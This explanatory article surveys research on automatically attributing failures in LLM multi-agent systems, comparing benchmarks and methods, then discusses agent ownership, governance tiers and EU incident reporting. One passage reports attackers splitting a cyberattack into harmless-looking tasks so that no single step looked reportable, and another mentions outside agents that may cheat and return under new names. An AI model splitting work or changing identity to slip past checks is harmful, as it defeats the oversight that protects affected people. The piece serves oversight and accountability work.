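Reading the logs by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced automated failure attribution as a research problem. For that study, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and had to settle these by discussion.

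The experts looked for what the paper calls the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. The pair (i, t) identifies the agent that made the mistake and the step at which it occurred. Correcting the mistake leaves the steps before t unchanged, and the later steps follow from the correction.

Either correcting the date or having the assessment agent open the form would have saved the burst pipe claim. The misread date meets the definition because it came first, but that rule is only a convention. The insurer might gain more from changing the assessment agent, because some triage agent will misread handwriting again.

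An attribution method uses the log of a failed run to predict which agent and which step were responsible. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Some researchers also count predictions within a few steps of the right one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, reports these in a separate score.

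Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model, mostly GPT-4o, to find the error in a log. They gave it the whole log at once, showed it the log one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 126 logs of at most ten steps from automatically assembled teams and 58 mostly longer logs, of up to 130 steps, from Magentic-One.

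Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent responsible, with 53.5 percent accuracy, while going step by step worked best for finding the step where the error occurred, with 14.2 percent. Both figures are averages over the two sets of logs and over tests in which the methods were or were not given the correct answer to the task. Random guesses would have found the step about 12 percent of the time, and on the longest logs the step accuracy of all three methods was close to zero. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently improve accuracy.

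### Tracing the error through a graph

Newer methods first identify which steps depended on which. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced one such method, CHIEF, which converts the log into a hierarchical causal graph and searches the graph for the error.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method, EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and follows the information backwards to the steps that produced it. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for agents that kept repeating themselves without progress. The two searches yield at most four candidates, and a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. Without the search for repetition, step accuracy on the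 short logs fell from 50 to 33 percent.

The dual-view method in *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a view of the whole log with a closer look at one part of it. A model lists everything that looks wrong and links one step to a later one only if it judges the first both necessary and sufficient for the second. It then uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

The second stage then tests the neighbouring steps. The method writes a corrected version of the log, and a model simulates the outcome with only the first i steps corrected. S(i) is the similarity between that outcome and the correct answer, so S(i) − S(i − 1) is how much correcting step i adds. The method follows the links to the steps whose correction adds most and chooses among them. This stage raised average accuracy from 30.1 to 32.7 percent but lengthened the analysis from about 32 to 300 seconds.

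In one example, a team had to find the character missing from a line of code. At step 8, the agent that browsed the web returned incomplete definitions. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking, and at step 12 another agent made up an answer from them. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because, by its analysis, correcting either earlier step would not have been enough to prevent it. Someone repairing the team would still want to know about the browsing agent's error.

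### Whether the scores can be compared

The table gives accuracy on Who&When. The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models for the answer.

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
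| GPT-4o, whole log | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DCFA, average of six models | not reported | 20.7% | not reported | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |
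| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

Accuracy has clearly improved since 2025, but the table isn't a fair basis for ranking the newer methods, which ran on different models and received different information. DCFA receives the correct answer to the task, while EMFA works without it. Staff could realistically supply that answer for the burst pipe, since they know by now that the policy covered the damage, but not for an estimate of a hotel's lost income.

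Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only half of the benchmark, because all their percentages are consistent with 28 long logs and 63 short ones. Their long logs average 29 steps, compared with the 52 that Wang and colleagues report for the full set, so their half may have been easier. The best step accuracy on the long logs, 39.3 percent, would then be 11 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 58 percent.

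EMFA beats CHIEF by two logs out of 58 on the long logs. Liao and colleagues also took some competitors' scores from the original papers. They list a step accuracy of 26.8 percent on the long logs for ECHO, an earlier method, while Wang and colleagues rebuilt ECHO from its description and got 16.7 percent on average.

It is therefore unclear whether elaborate methods still beat asking a good model a simple question. Zheng and colleagues found signs that models could do better than their answers suggest. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. On the short logs, the classifier found the right step 48 percent of the time using activations from a Qwen model, which managed at most 14 percent when asked directly. However, only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

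Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, may settle some of this. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it contains 12,326 failed runs, which its developers made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the new run only if it failed. The cause is thus known without relying on expert opinion, although an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

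### Good enough for repair, but not for blame

For repairs, a method that finds the exact step in a third of long logs can still save time, because staff can check its suggestion. For example, they can replace 17 May with 11 May in the handoff, rerun the claim several times from that point in a sandbox, and see whether the team of agents now accepts it. EMFA and DCFA skip this check and instead use a model to predict what would have happened with the correction.

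Knowing roughly where the error occurred also helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each full Magentic-One log, it came within five steps of the error 43 percent of the time. All three of their methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

Totals can also mislead if a method is wrong more often about one agent's failures than about another's. Suppose the triage agent caused 60 of the insurer's last 100 failures and the assessment agent caused 40. A method that names the right agent 75 percent of the time in both cases would attribute 55 failures to triage and rank the agents correctly. A method that is right in 60 percent of the triage failures and 95 percent of the assessment failures would attribute only 38 to triage and 62 to assessment, which reverses the ranking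 even though its overall accuracy is almost the same, at 74 percent. The insurer should therefore check a sample of the results for each agent by hand.

None of these methods is accurate enough for assigning blame. Even the one with the highest agent accuracy in the table names the wrong agent in almost one case in five. The benchmark also has exactly one right answer per run, so methods score by naming a culprit, and it can't show whether they would recognise a failure that had none. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid and warn that using it without human oversight could lead people to misjudge who was responsible.

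### A named owner for each agent

Nobody can hold an agent accountable, so responsibility has to rest with people. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

Staff can know which agent caused the harm and still be unable to determine who was responsible for it. Several agents may share an account with no assigned owner, or the company's identity system may not link agents to their owners. An agent may also work for several departments without recording which one requested a task.

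The insurer could make the head of claims intake responsible for the triage agent, the head of assessment for the assessment agent and the finance director for the payment agent. But nobody would be responsible for the meaning of "complete" or "urgent", because no single agent controls it. The team therefore also needs an owner who is responsible for the handoffs, the shared files and the rules that all the agents use.

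Reid and colleagues would assign such roles in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive step afterwards. The team's owner would answer for the drift in the meaning of "urgent" even though no agent made an identifiable mistake. This is fair only if she can see the logs, change the instructions and stop the team, since otherwise she would be blamed for a system she couldn't control.

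An agent bought from a supplier still needs an owner. Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and the supplier of the agent or its model as jointly deploying one agent. The insurer would want its contract with the supplier to state who investigates a fault in the model and how quickly the supplier must hand over its records.

### When other organisations' agents take part

Everything so far assumes that the insurer can inspect every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

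Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. The insurer's three agents are an example, as long as nobody outside the insurer connects another agent. The insurer can require complete logs, assign owners and stop the whole team.

In federated governance, several organisations' agents work under shared rules, such as those of a marketplace. Suppose the insurer's agent looks for a plumber there and tells a repair firm's agent that it has "authorised 4,000 dollars". The insurer means a ceiling, but the firm's agent takes it as an order for work worth 4,000 dollars. In each company's log, its own agent appears to have behaved correctly. The misunderstanding can be found only by comparing the two logs, and the plumber may have done the work by then. Neither company can force the other to hand over its log.

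The marketplace would need rules for this before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way to verify who is behind each agent, and a common log that no participant can alter without being noticed. Each company would sign the entries about its own agents. A signature commits the company to its account of an action, though it doesn't prove that the action happened. Reid and colleagues also recommend shared definitions of terms such as "authorise payment", and a cooling-off period in which people can cancel a deal.

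In open environments, no common rules bind the agents. An unknown agent may contact the insurer about a claim, and no authority can say whom it represents. If it cheats, it can return under another name. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Voluntary identity standards help only with agents whose owners adopt them, so the insurer often won't be able to trace the outside agents involved in a failure. It can still keep a full record of what its own agents do, treat outside agents as potentially hostile, and limit what its own agents may do in response to them.

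An organisation can move into a more demanding tier without changing anything itself. This happens to the insurer when policyholders start filing claims through their own agents.

### Official guidance and incident reports

For governing individual agents, Reid and colleagues refer organisations to two government publications from 2026: Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They cite the Singapore framework for two measures that also help trace failures. A company can register agents in its ordinary access-management system, and organisations whose agents work together can map which data will cross between them.

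Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The European Commission drafted guidelines on how to apply it. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz objected that the draft was written for incidents with one faulty system and one triggering event.

They cite Germany's fuel market as an example of harm without a single faulty system. Pricing algorithms there reacted to each other, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. If companies are asked only whether their own systems malfunctioned, every company in such a case could honestly answer no, and nobody would file a report. Their example of harm that builds up over many events is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided it into tasks that looked harmless separately,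 so no single task would clearly have counted as a reportable incident.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and cumulative harm. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents, because outsiders may notice a pattern that no participating company can see. The fuel algorithms were not LLM agents, but LLM agents would raise the same reporting problem. Their criticism applies to the draft, which they expected to become binding in August 2026, so a company has to check the final text and the dates in force before relying on it.

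Even if organisations had to report serious incidents, the reports would leave out most of what others could learn from. Reid and colleagues note that public databases record AI failures only after they become known, and that companies worried about their reputation have little reason to disclose other failures. If the insurer's payment check stops a transfer that no one approved, no harm occurs and the insurer may have nothing to report, even though another insurer with the same arrangement could have the same fault.
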